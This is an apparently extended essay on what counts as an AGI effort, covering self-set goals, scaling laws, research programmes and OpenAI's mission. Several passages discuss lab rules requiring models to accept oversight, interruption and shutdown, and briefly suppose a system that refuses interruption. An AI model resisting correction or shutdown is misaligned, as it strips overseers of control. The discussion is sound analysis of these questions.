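A system can be open-ended without setting its own goals. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo as open-ended because it kept finding strategies that surprised experts and that experts could learn from. But AlphaGo was a narrow system with one goal, winning at Go, and people gave it that goal. Their paper's title makes a claim about superhuman intelligence, and they say ordinary language models had already brought significant progress toward AGI in the sense of human-level performance on many tasks.

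### The argument, premise by premise

Spelled out, the argument against most labs has three premises:

1. General intelligence requires self-set goals.
2. A project that does not seek self-set goals does not seek general intelligence.
3. Most labs do not seek self-set goals.

It would follow that most labs are not making an AGI effort.

The first premise has some support in the way people define AGI. OpenAI's charter refers to "highly autonomous systems", and *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) makes a numerical autonomy score one of the conditions for "Full AGI". But on that scale a program that follows a fixed script can score at least 0.95 for autonomy on its own workflow, so the score evidently measures working without help. The "Ultimate AGI" in *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) improves itself without human intervention, but it still does so "given a certain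 goal, possibly vague and high-level". In *Pathways to AGI*, Fletcher and Khan (2026) reviewed researchers' definitions and found that the recurring themes were adaptation, learning, transfer, open environments and action under constraint, but not setting one's own goals.

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein, Legg and colleagues, 2023) presents the best-known framework that separates the two ideas. It rates systems by performance and by generality, which is either narrow or general. A "Competent" AGI does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile and an "Exceptional" one the 99th. The tasks include learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help.

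Autonomy has its own scale, which runs from no AI through tool, consultant, collaborator and expert to a fully autonomous agent. A consultant does substantial work but "only when invoked by a human". Greater capability makes the higher levels feasible but not compulsory, so people could build an AGI and choose not to let it act autonomously.

Later work has made the same separation in practice. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) holds an agent's model, tools, environment and request constant and varies only the user's role, which yields five levels of autonomy from one set of abilities. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), a scheme for use inside a large company, rates what an agent can do separately from what it is allowed to do.

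None of this refutes the first premise, because someone who thinks that goals are part of intelligence will reject Morris and colleagues' initial decision to define AGI by capabilities. A more helpful case is a hypothetical system that can do any intellectual job as well as an experienced professional, including jobs it has to learn from scratch, but does nothing unless someone asks. If asked to run a cancer laboratory, it runs the laboratory for as long as that person wants.

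Denying that this system is an AGI would be very odd. It can do jobs that consist largely of choosing goals, such as directing a research foundation, so it can choose goals when asked. It doesn't do so unprompted, but that seems to reflect its motivation rather than its intelligence.

Defenders of the premise can reply that humans, the only clear example of general intelligence, have purposes that nobody assigned to them. But evolution gave people hunger and curiosity, and their upbringing shaped much of what else they want. If originating a goal means developing it from drives that came from elsewhere, a robot arm designed to seek progress already does something similar on a tiny scale. Under a stricter definition, even humans may not originate their goals.

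A system that sets its own goals is not necessarily intelligent. For example, a ten-line program could pick a random number and then count to it.

The second premise fails even if the first is true. As with continual learning, a lab can sincerely pursue AGI while being mistaken about what it requires. It might also expect self-set goals to appear without special effort.

The third premise is true or false depending on the kind of self-set goal:

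| Ability | Does AGI need it? | Do labs work on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Planning toward a given goal | Yes | Nearly all labs that build agents do |
| Choosing what to learn | Probably, if the system must master unfamiliar jobs | Some do, including Google DeepMind and Sutton's group |
| Originating final goals | Doubtful | OpenAI and Microsoft design against it |

The first premise is most plausible if "self-set goals" refers to planning and choosing what to learn, but labs do work on both. The third premise is most plausible if the term refers to self-set final goals, which an AGI does not seem to need. The argument looks convincing only when the term changes meaning between premises.

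### Labs that design against independent goals

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI told models to obey users and developers except in specific categories of request (OpenAI, 2025). A year later the company reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It called the first "the foundation of this approach", according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

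The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec gives models more room for judgment, but that judgment is about what other people want. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says models need to understand intentions and values to handle situations their instructions don't cover. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi quotes a passage warning that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants undermines human agency "by substituting its own judgment". OpenAI also added a section asking models to support oversight, correction and shutdown.

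OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* describes even the company's own mission, benefiting humanity, as "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". If OpenAI trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, it would be deciding moral questions for a huge number of people.

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, from September 2026, more bluntly says that models must not "independently initiate goals" or keep working after their authorisation expires, and must accept interruption and shutdown, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026). NDTV Profit's *Microsoft Publishes 'Humanist AI' Code Of Conduct As Superintelligence Looms* adds that the company is willing to give up some capability, generality or autonomy if an unrestricted system would undermine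 human control.

These documents describe intentions. According to CNA, OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec, and Microsoft plans to revise its draft before using it to guide development from 2027. Still, a company has little reason to forbid its models to start their own projects unless it expects to have models that could, so the prohibitions are, if anything, slight evidence that these companies aim to build such models.

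### What is being built and what ought to be

Requiring AGI efforts to aim at systems that set their own final goals would exclude OpenAI and Microsoft, because they try to keep people in charge, but would include a reckless competitor with the same technology. The self-improvement criterion has the same fault.

The criterion also mixes two questions that people need to ask separately: whether a lab is trying to build a system that can do any intellectual job, which is a question of fact, and whether such a system should have purposes of its own, which is a question about what people ought to build. Someone can answer "certainly not" to the second question and still want the most general system possible. If the definition of AGI includes independent goals, that person has to say they oppose AGI, and a dispute about safety or ethics becomes a dispute about who is a real AGI researcher.

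A definition can also include the opposite value. Fletcher and Khan prefer to speak of "Artificial Multiple Intelligences", and one mark of these is the ability to pursue long tasks while still accepting interruption and correction. A system that refused to be interrupted would lack that mark, however capable it was. Accepting interruption is a sensible thing to want from a system, but using it as a test of intelligence, like requiring independence, confuses what we value with what intelligence is.

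Hughes and colleagues, who are among the leading advocates of open-endedness, argue that nobody should try to build a powerful open-ended system that people cannot understand or guide. They also say that nobody yet knows how to direct such a system toward an objective without making it less open-ended. If this is impossible, keeping control will mean giving up some capability, and Microsoft's willingness to accept less generality will matter a good deal.

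### Finding problems in science

The best reply in defense of the criterion is that a system that cannot find its own problems cannot do original science. Besides answering questions, scientists notice that an accepted result looks wrong, or that two fields are studying the same thing under different names, and much of their originality comes from noticing such things. A machine that needed someone else to do this would lack one of the most important abilities of human intelligence. Hughes and colleagues argue similarly that a superhuman intelligence would have to create, refute and refine its own explanatory knowledge, and that a fixed collection of human data is unlikely to teach it how.

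The reply is right about finding problems, and it justifies asking what a lab is doing about this, especially since people still supplied most of the central ideas in the AI research described earlier. But it doesn't show that a system needs independent final goals. A biologist whose employer tells her to work on malaria can find a problem nobody had thought of, and a system told to discover something important about malaria might do the same. Both must be able to choose what to investigate, but someone else can set their purpose.

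An experiment could help to settle how well a system can choose its own research questions. Researchers would give the system a scientific field, a laboratory and a budget, but no question and no score, and give several human teams the same. Experts would rate every question without knowing who chose it and before seeing any results. They would rate all of them because a person who picked out the system's best questions would be doing part of its work. Some years later, the researchers would check which questions had led to productive work by other scientists. Novelty alone would not be enough, because an open-ended system can keep producing obscure theorems or useless proteins.

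Two further comparisons would make the result more informative. First, the same system could work on questions chosen by experts. If it answered those well but its own questions were poor, finding problems would be a separate ability that it lacked. Second, researchers could train two copies of a model, one only to carry out requests and one also to pursue its own goals. A large and lasting advantage for the copy with its own goals would be evidence that original science needs self-generated goals. If the other copy did just as well when told to find something worth knowing, the scientific case for the criterion would be very weak.

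## Whether scaling is itself AGI research

The criteria examined so far all require something beyond scaling, whether that is a system that keeps learning, helps to build its successor or chooses its own goals. Supporters of scaling doubt that a lab needs a separate project for any of these. If the scaling hypothesis is right, a lab that trains a bigger model is doing AGI research. Critics say that training a bigger model is not in itself AGI research.

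The case for scaling has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A model's performance improves predictably with training compute.
2. The range of things it can do widens too.
3. AGI needs nothing that this process won't eventually produce.
4. Scaling is therefore direct work on AGI.

OpenAI's chief scientist defends a similar view. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most techniques in modern AI only harness the intelligence that comes from one much simpler process, training a program to compress a very large body of data. Compression and prediction are equivalent, because a program that predicts text well can store it in fewer bits. A token it gave a probability of 1/2 takes one bit, and one it gave 1/64 takes six.

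Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) makes the historical case for scaling. Researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision repeatedly built human knowledge into their programs, which helped for a while. Each time, simpler methods based on search or learning overtook those programs once computers were fast enough. Sutton concluded that general methods able to exploit growing computing power work best in the long run.

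Supporters of language models often cite Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson", but it only partly supports their case. Deep Blue is one of its success stories, yet making it a thousand times faster would only have produced a better chess player. The essay describes the kind of method to look for, without implying that anyone has found the last one needed. Sutton himself is working on agents that learn from experience instead of on language models.

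### The law behind the first premise

The first premise has the best evidence. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models, with sizes from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters and 5 to 500 billion tokens of text. They fitted this formula to the results:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ.

- *L* is the loss, the usual name for the average penalty, −log *p*, that a model receives when it predicts text.
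- *E* is the loss of an ideal predictor, the part that no model can remove.
- *A*/*N*ᵅ is the extra loss from having only *N* parameters.
- *B*/*D*ᵝ is the extra loss from training on only *D* tokens.

The team estimated the constants from its models and published *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives

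1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94.

With ten times as many parameters and ten times as much text, it gives

1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086 ≈ 1.81.

Since compute is roughly 6*ND*, the second model needs about 5.9 × 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times as many as the first. This increase halves the part of the loss that a better model could remove, from about 0.25 to 0.12, and another hundredfold increase would halve it again. Between the first model and the second, the geometric mean of the probability given to the correct token rises only from about 14 to 16 percent.

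The formula also shows how to divide a fixed budget. The loss is lowest when

α*A*/*N*ᵅ = β*B*/*D*ᵝ,

and because the two exponents are similar, size and data should grow at about the same rate. This contradicted the advice of an influential 2020 study led by Jared Kaplan, on which a tenfold increase in compute called for a model 5.5 times as large but only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their version on the budget of Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. They predicted that a model a quarter of the size, with over four times the data, would do better for the same compute. They built it, called it Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher on a large range of tests, including by more than 7 percentage points on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects.

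The published constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from one of the original charts and found that the fitting program had stopped too early. With their corrected constants, the floor is 1.82 instead of 1.69, and the tenfold increase in size and data lowers the loss from about 1.97 to 1.89. The corrected formula supports the main recommendation better than the original did, since it calls for around 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio Chinchilla had, while the original constants implied about 70. So researchers know fairly well how to divide training compute between model size and data, but are less sure how much further the loss can fall.

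### From predicting text to doing things

But the formula predicts loss, while the first premise is about performance. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) warns that loss can be an imperfect proxy for how well a model does on language tasks. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) discusses two complications: emergent abilities, which appear rather suddenly as models grow, and inverse scaling, where larger models do worse on some tasks.

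Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, has published figures that show how far loss and ability can come apart. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that the loss measures only a raw pre-trained model and does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, gives Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's models on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks:

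| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI measured these losses on its own code, so they are comparable with one another but not with the 1.94 in the example above. o3 scores 22 points more than GPT-4o with almost the same loss, and GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores below o1 and o3. OpenAI had trained o1 and o3 with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, and the loss does not reflect that training. Three of Anthropic's models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had nearly identical losses and scored 130, 133 and 140.

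The table also contains some support for scaling. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 was a reasoning model, and the one with the lower loss scored 10 points higher.

Pachocki accepts much of the objection. According to Mint's *What is perplexity metric*, he concedes that perplexity, another way of expressing the loss, does not directly correspond to any task people care about and misses the gains from reasoning. He cares about it because he expects a lower loss to bring entirely new abilities, and he thinks small reductions near the floor will matter more than large ones did earlier. His best example is mathematics, where OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for over a year and they began to produce groundbreaking results once the loss reached about 0.76. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, believes the account but points out that many things were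 improving at the same time, so the lower loss may not have caused the jump.

Performance has also risen fairly steadily over time. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, describes METR's estimates of the length of programming tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a person. The figure was about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, though the latter could be anywhere from 5 to 66 hours. This is good evidence that AI keeps getting better, but it doesn't establish the premise that performance improves predictably with compute, because the methods were changing as well. Steady improvement is also hard to define, since Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI ability is like a thermometer, where each degree represents the same increase in heat.

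### Breadth, and skill that money can buy

The second premise has support for language models that it lacked for Deep Blue. People write about nearly everything, so a model that predicts text better has probably improved in many subjects at once. Hoffmann and colleagues compared Chinchilla and Gopher on 19 kinds of text, including medical abstracts, legal documents, computer code and film subtitles, and found that Chinchilla predicted all of them better.

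However, all 19 are kinds of text that people had already written a lot of. The loss is an average over material that resembles the training data, so it gives little evidence of how a model would do at a job for which no such material exists. The ability to learn such a job is a large part of what Wang and Goertzel meant by generality.

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC tests, made the broader objection in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that a developer can bring a system to almost any level of skill at a task by supplying enough training data or built-in knowledge. High scores therefore do not show intelligence, which he defined as how efficiently a system turns experience into new skills. Suppose two systems each solve 90 of 100 unfamiliar puzzles, but one practised on 20 puzzles beforehand and the other on 20 million. On Chollet's view, the first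 is far more intelligent and more likely to do well on a different kind of puzzle.

A supporter of scaling can reply that how a model got its skills hardly matters if it has enough of them. This is a good reply under OpenAI's definition of AGI, which does not mention efficiency. A lab could train a model for one occupation after another until it could do most of the work in the economy. Under a definition that requires learning, the reply fails unless training on many tasks also makes a model better at picking up new ones. That may well happen, since someone who has learned six languages usually finds the seventh easier, but the formula for loss does not predict it.

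### Doubts about the third premise

Most critics reject the third premise, that AGI needs nothing else. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a report by a panel of 24 researchers on the future of AI research, including a chapter on AGI (AAAI, 2025). Of the 475 respondents to the accompanying survey, 76 percent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

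The sample was mostly academic. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* puts the share from universities at 67 percent, and *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* puts the share from companies at 19 percent. Academics see less of the largest unreleased models, which is a reason to discount their forecasts a little, but they also have less money at stake. The survey also found that only 23 percent put the direct pursuit of AGI ahead of designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, so many respondents were judging a project they did not consider the field's main goal.

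Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, who contributed to the report, said that investing so much in scaling without a comparable effort to understand the results "always seemed to me to be misplaced", a comment repeated in TechSpot's story *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy*. Someone could agree with him and still believe that scaling will work.

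Ilya Sutskever is one of two prominent doubters of scaling who now run or lead research at companies built around other ideas. He co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist before starting Safe Superintelligence in 2024, with safe superintelligence as its only planned product. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025, he called the years from 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and said the field was returning to an age of research, this time with big computers. He thought that making models a hundred times larger would change a lot but not transform everything, because they generalise much worse than people do. He said his company was investigating its own ideas about generalisation, but declined to describe them.

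Yann LeCun left Meta, where he had led AI research for years, and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (AMI Labs). The company builds world models, which predict how a situation will change and what effect an action would have. LeCun thinks text contains too little information about the physical world to train such models. He also thinks it is wasteful to predict every detail of a video, since nobody can foresee how each leaf on a tree will move. His preferred design, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), hides part of a video, converts both the visible and the hidden part into abstract summaries, and learns to predict the hidden part's summary from the visible part's. The summaries can leave out the movement of the leaves, and the system can still predict that a car will turn left.

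Neither man objects to using large computers, but both disagree with OpenAI about what to run on them. Their companies are therefore evidence that serious researchers doubt the third premise, but not that AGI will be cheap.

### What happened after the survey

ARC-AGI-3, the third of Chollet's tests, came out in March 2026. An agent plays small turn-based games without instructions and has to discover what its actions do and what counts as winning. It scores higher if it takes few actions compared with people. Humans could solve every game, but the leading models scored under 1 percent. In November, ARC Prize, which runs the test, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3 percent on the standard setup and 100 percent on one adapted for OpenAI's models.

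The critics had reason to expect slower progress than that. A system that works out the rules of an unfamiliar game is doing more than repeating solutions from its training data, and anyone who said in March that language models couldn't do this was wrong within eight months. But the result does not settle Chollet's complaint about efficiency. The score counts the moves an agent makes in the game but not its earlier practice, which can include millions of small games generated by a lab for training.

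It also supports the scaling hypothesis less than it might seem to, because GPT-6.2 Astra's developers had changed the training, not just made a larger copy of the models that had failed in March. Some of them could name the ideas responsible. The AAAI question was ambiguous in the same way. A respondent who thought in early 2025 that scaling current approaches would fail, and that new ones would succeed, could feel vindicated by the same result.

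In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, and their claim is only about which abilities are improving fastest.

One likely reason for the gap is that reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the result. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic, interviewed by Patel in *How Does Claude 4 Think?*, said in 2025 that the method had finally worked "given the right feedback loop", but so far conclusively only in mathematics and competitive programming. Benchmarks also favor checkable work. Lee observes that they mostly consist of well-defined, self-contained tasks, while at work it is often unclear what needs doing or whether someone has done it well. Even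 in ARC-AGI-3, where the agent is not told how to win, the software can check whether it has won.

If good judgment about open-ended work requires feedback that no automatic check can give, then more compute for the same kind of training may never produce it, and the third premise is false. But labs can also pay experts to grade the work or have one model grade another, and skills from checkable tasks may transfer to open-ended work. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, agents abandoned promising research directions within a day, which suggests that the transfer was still poor in mid-2026.

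### Whether the leading labs only scale

The leading labs have been doing more than paying for larger runs of the previous year's method, which is all that scaling alone would involve.

Kaplan writes that better training algorithms have been the main source of recent growth in model capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used under 10²⁶ operations of training compute. In *backslashN's Shortform*, the LessWrong user backslashN (2026) relays a clarification that this figure includes reinforcement learning. One reply there notes that the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, may have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models. Even so, outsiders had generally overestimated how much compute the models used.

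OpenAI's record supports the same conclusion for a different period. Its pre-training loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and the blogger thezvi infers that nearly all of the company's progress in that time came from reasoning models and other training after pre-training. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, a change that roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* argues that Anthropic had a similar one-off acceleration in late 2025, when it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning. METR instead attributes most of that acceleration to AI assistance, but on either account Anthropic did more than buy extra computers.

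Pre-training then began to improve again. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two lines to OpenAI's data and found that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. Larger runs and better methods would both lower the loss, so we can't tell from the trend alone which was responsible. OpenAI also concedes that its test set is small.

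It may be impossible to divide credit for gains exactly between scaling and better methods. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements in method are only worthwhile in large models. In an example with invented numbers, a technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. A lab that adopted the technique and enlarged its model in the same year could not attribute the gain to only one of the two changes.

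Learning how to scale is itself research. In 2020 and 2021, most labs made their models too large and trained them on too little text. GPT-3, for example, had only about 1.7 tokens per parameter. Nobody noticed the problem until Hoffmann's team trained its 400 models. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that switching to the Chinchilla recipe was equivalent to having between 1.75 and 4 times as much compute, with larger gains for larger models. Much of the compute used in AI research goes to experiments like those 400 models, which is why Kaplan can play down the size of individual training runs and still call compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

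The leading labs do research on general-purpose systems, but more efficient training is just as valuable to a company that only wants a cheaper chatbot.

### Compute thresholds in law

Lawmakers have often used training compute to decide which developers to regulate. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, covers developers of foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵. The larger model in the worked example, at 5.9 × 10²⁵, would fall between the two thresholds.

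These thresholds have a practical advantage over the criteria in the surveys, because a developer knows roughly how much compute a run will need before it starts and cannot reduce that amount by removing a term from its website. More efficient methods can reduce it, however. If efficiency tripled every year, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations today would need only about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, and a law with a fixed threshold would gradually stop covering models as capable as those it covers today.

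Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish warned that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs on its own could miss some highly capable models, and said it had already left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most companies because he thinks it trains more efficiently than its competitors. That makes the recommendation more credible.

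Lowering the threshold would help a regulator find dangerous models, but it would not help anyone identify AGI efforts. The early steps of the Alberta Plan train a single linear unit, and NARS runs on an ordinary computer, so both would be exempt under any threshold a legislature is likely to choose. A company could exceed 10²⁵ with a general-purpose model that it intends only for answering customers' questions. The laws use the amount of training compute as a rough guide to what a model might be able to do, not to what its developer is trying to achieve.

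Pachocki has proposed limits based partly on loss instead, which would at least account for better pre-training methods. Kaplan objects that such a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3, and might push developers to use reinforcement learning even more heavily. He prefers combining several measures, including tests of finished models and outside auditors who work inside the companies.

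### Scaling and a rival as research programmes

No single result is likely to refute the scaling hypothesis, since its supporters can always say that the model was too small. The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos thought that most important theories were protected in this way and proposed judging them by their record over time. In *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1970), he described a research programme as a sustained line of work with a "hard core" of assumptions that its members refuse to give up. When predictions fail, they revise auxiliary assumptions instead. They also have a plan for which problems to solve next.

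A programme is progressive if its revisions lead to new predictions and some of these come true, and degenerating if they only explain failures away. When Uranus strayed from its calculated orbit, astronomers kept Newton's laws and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it. They worked out where the planet should be, and in 1846 they found Neptune close to that position. If they had invented a new invisible planet for every discrepancy and never seen one, Newton's programme would have been degenerating.

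The core claim of the scaling programme is that general learning methods, given enough compute and data, lead to general intelligence. Hoffmann's team kept this claim but revised an auxiliary assumption about how to divide a compute budget between model size and training data. The revision predicted that a much smaller model would beat Gopher. Few people expected this, but the smaller model, Chinchilla, did beat it. Neptune was discovered in a similar way, when astronomers kept Newton's laws but revised their assumption about the number of planets, which led them to predict where a new one would be.

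The years from 2023 to 2025 are harder to judge. Pre-training at OpenAI barely advanced apart from GPT-4.5, which the reasoning models soon outperformed. Supporters then treated reinforcement learning as a second thing to scale. This implied that models would improve most where their outputs could be checked automatically, and they did. The revised programme was therefore progressive by Lakatos's standard, although the revision could look like an excuse.

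The scaling hypothesis became vaguer, however. In 2020 "known methods" meant predicting the next token, and by 2026 the phrase covered reinforcement learning, long reasoning and agents with tools. If supporters count each new method as known as soon as it works, no result can disprove the hypothesis, and it no longer specifies what AGI requires.

The programme's predictions about new abilities are also weak. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, remarked about OpenAI's chart that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. In his post, Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not say which. A Lakatosian would want him to name one in advance, preferably an open-ended one, such as running a research project that independent experts judge worthwhile. The programme has therefore been progressive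 about loss and checkable tasks, but its third premise has led to very few falsifiable predictions.

LeCun's programme has a different core claim, that intelligence depends on predicting the world in abstract terms and planning with those predictions. It has had at least one clear success. In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), a team at Meta that included LeCun trained a model on over a million hours of internet video and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. Without further training, the model could plan the movements of robot arms in laboratories it had never seen, and the arms picked up and moved objects there. This confirmed, to a modest extent, the programme's prediction that watching video would teach a system enough to act.

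His predictions about the competition have been less accurate. In 2022 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that even a "GPT-5000" would not learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Language models soon answered such questions correctly. He had offered the example as a limit of learning from text, though the failed prediction does not refute his core position, because a system could know the answer and still be unable to control a robot.

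On present evidence, scaling has a much better record than LeCun's programme, which has far fewer results to judge it by. Lakatos would not have told LeCun to give up, because he thought programmes that were behind sometimes recovered. He held that it could be rational to stay with one as long as its members were honest about how it compared with its rivals.

Both count as attempts at AGI if the people doing the work accept the programme's core ideas and choose their next problems because of them. For these people, enlarging a model can be a way to test the central question. A company that applies Hoffmann's formula to train a larger customer-service model is using a result of the programme without taking part in it, much as an airline uses Newton's laws without doing physics research.

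## How company mission statements relate to research programmes

A company can have a mission without having a research programme. A mission statement gives only the ultimate purpose, while people who share a research programme can usually name the problem they will work on next and explain why. OpenAI's mission, to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, would suit a lab that enlarged language models, one that built LeCun's world models, or one that built nothing itself and helped a competitor.

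Mission language, meaning an organisation's official statements about its ultimate purpose, can affect research by setting priorities. It can also create a legal duty, attract staff and money, or justify a strategy that managers have already chosen, none of which requires any research. OpenAI has used its mission in all these ways. There is unusually good evidence of how it did so because Elon Musk, a co-founder, sued the company for abandoning its founding purpose, and the trial in spring 2026 made years of private email public.

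### Staff, money and a strategy already chosen

The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) describes a June 2015 email in which Sam Altman proposed a lab that would "create the first general AI", so the founders were discussing general AI in private months before the lab opened. In December, when Altman and Musk were drafting the public announcement, Musk wrote that the "whole point of this release is to attract top talent". He admitted in his draft that the pay would be low compared with other offers, so the lab had to rely partly on its purpose to recruit people.

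Openness helped with recruitment too. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever told Musk that sharing everything was the right strategy for hiring, at least for a while, but that the lab could share less as it got closer to building AI. Musk replied, "Yup." The founders were choosing their words with recruits in mind, but that doesn't make the mission insincere, since people who want to build AGI have good reason to recruit others who want the same thing.

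The mission also brought in donations. Musk gave $15.4 million in 2016 and $16 million in 2017. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Says No Contract Dictating His Early Donation to OpenAI* (2026), he testified that no contract set their terms and that he had relied on the corporate charter and his understanding of the founding mission.

Microsoft was harder to persuade than the donor, for whom a mission had been enough. It wanted a research direction it believed in. According to court filings reported by GeekWire, Microsoft's head of AI research, Harry Shum, told colleagues in 2018 that he had visited OpenAI and seen no immediate breakthrough in AGI. Microsoft invested $1 billion the next year. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, explained that he and his chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, had come to think OpenAI's work on transformers and language models was more promising than the alternatives.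 Google's lead also alarmed Scott.

OpenAI's for-profit structure shows how an organisation can use its mission to justify an existing plan. By September 2017 the founders were already arguing about control and equity in a proposed company. In 2019, Brockman and Sutskever, in *The OpenAI Mission*, presented the new structure as a way to "better pursue this mission", in particular by raising capital. They may well have been right that they needed the capital, but the mission alone did not determine how to raise it.

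### A legal duty, but to do what?

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. OpenAI's nonprofit controls the company. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) sets out the conditions. The company's mission must be identical to the nonprofit's, and on safety and security its directors may consider only that mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's safety committee can halt the release of a model.

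The California Attorney General (2025) secured a signed agreement that also requires OpenAI to publish its charter, report publicly at least once a year on progress toward the mission, and give 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to any change in the company's mission.

These duties have real force, but they have little influence on which research OpenAI does. They do not require it to work on a particular problem, or even to build AGI, because the mission concerns who benefits from AGI and OpenAI can serve it by helping another developer. In some circumstances, the directors might have to stop a project to fulfil the mission.

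Fortune (2026) reported that the jury in Musk's lawsuit found he had sued too late and did not rule on the merits. The case therefore did not clarify how far the founding purpose binds the company. Critics of the restructuring are still unhappy with it. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) calls the outcome "inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission", but a substantial improvement on the original proposal.

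### When the statement and the work come apart

In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan gave the classic account of organisations whose official statements don't match their daily work. They argued that organisations adopt the goals and formal structures their society considers proper because doing so brings legitimacy and resources. When these structures don't suit the work, the organisation "decouples" the two by keeping its goals vague, leaving the work to professionals and not inspecting the results too closely. A school, for example, can show visitors its qualified teachers and approved curriculum while the lessons vary enormously, without anyone lying.

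Parts of OpenAI's record appear to be at odds with its stated mission. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he knew of no full-time employees at the nonprofit before March 2026 and could not identify any research it had produced, according to The Next Web. The cap on investors' profits was meant to protect the mission, but it was so high that Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, doubted it was "terribly constraining". Mira Murati, then an OpenAI vice president, wrote in her notes that the most-cited goal inside the company in 2022 was $100 million in revenue.

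GeekWire cautions that the filings are a partial record selected to support Musk's claims, and Nadella might not have known about everything the nonprofit did. More importantly, these examples concern OpenAI's governance and finances. The subsidiary could have been working hard on AGI even if the nonprofit had little to do, and OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in the same year as Murati's notes.

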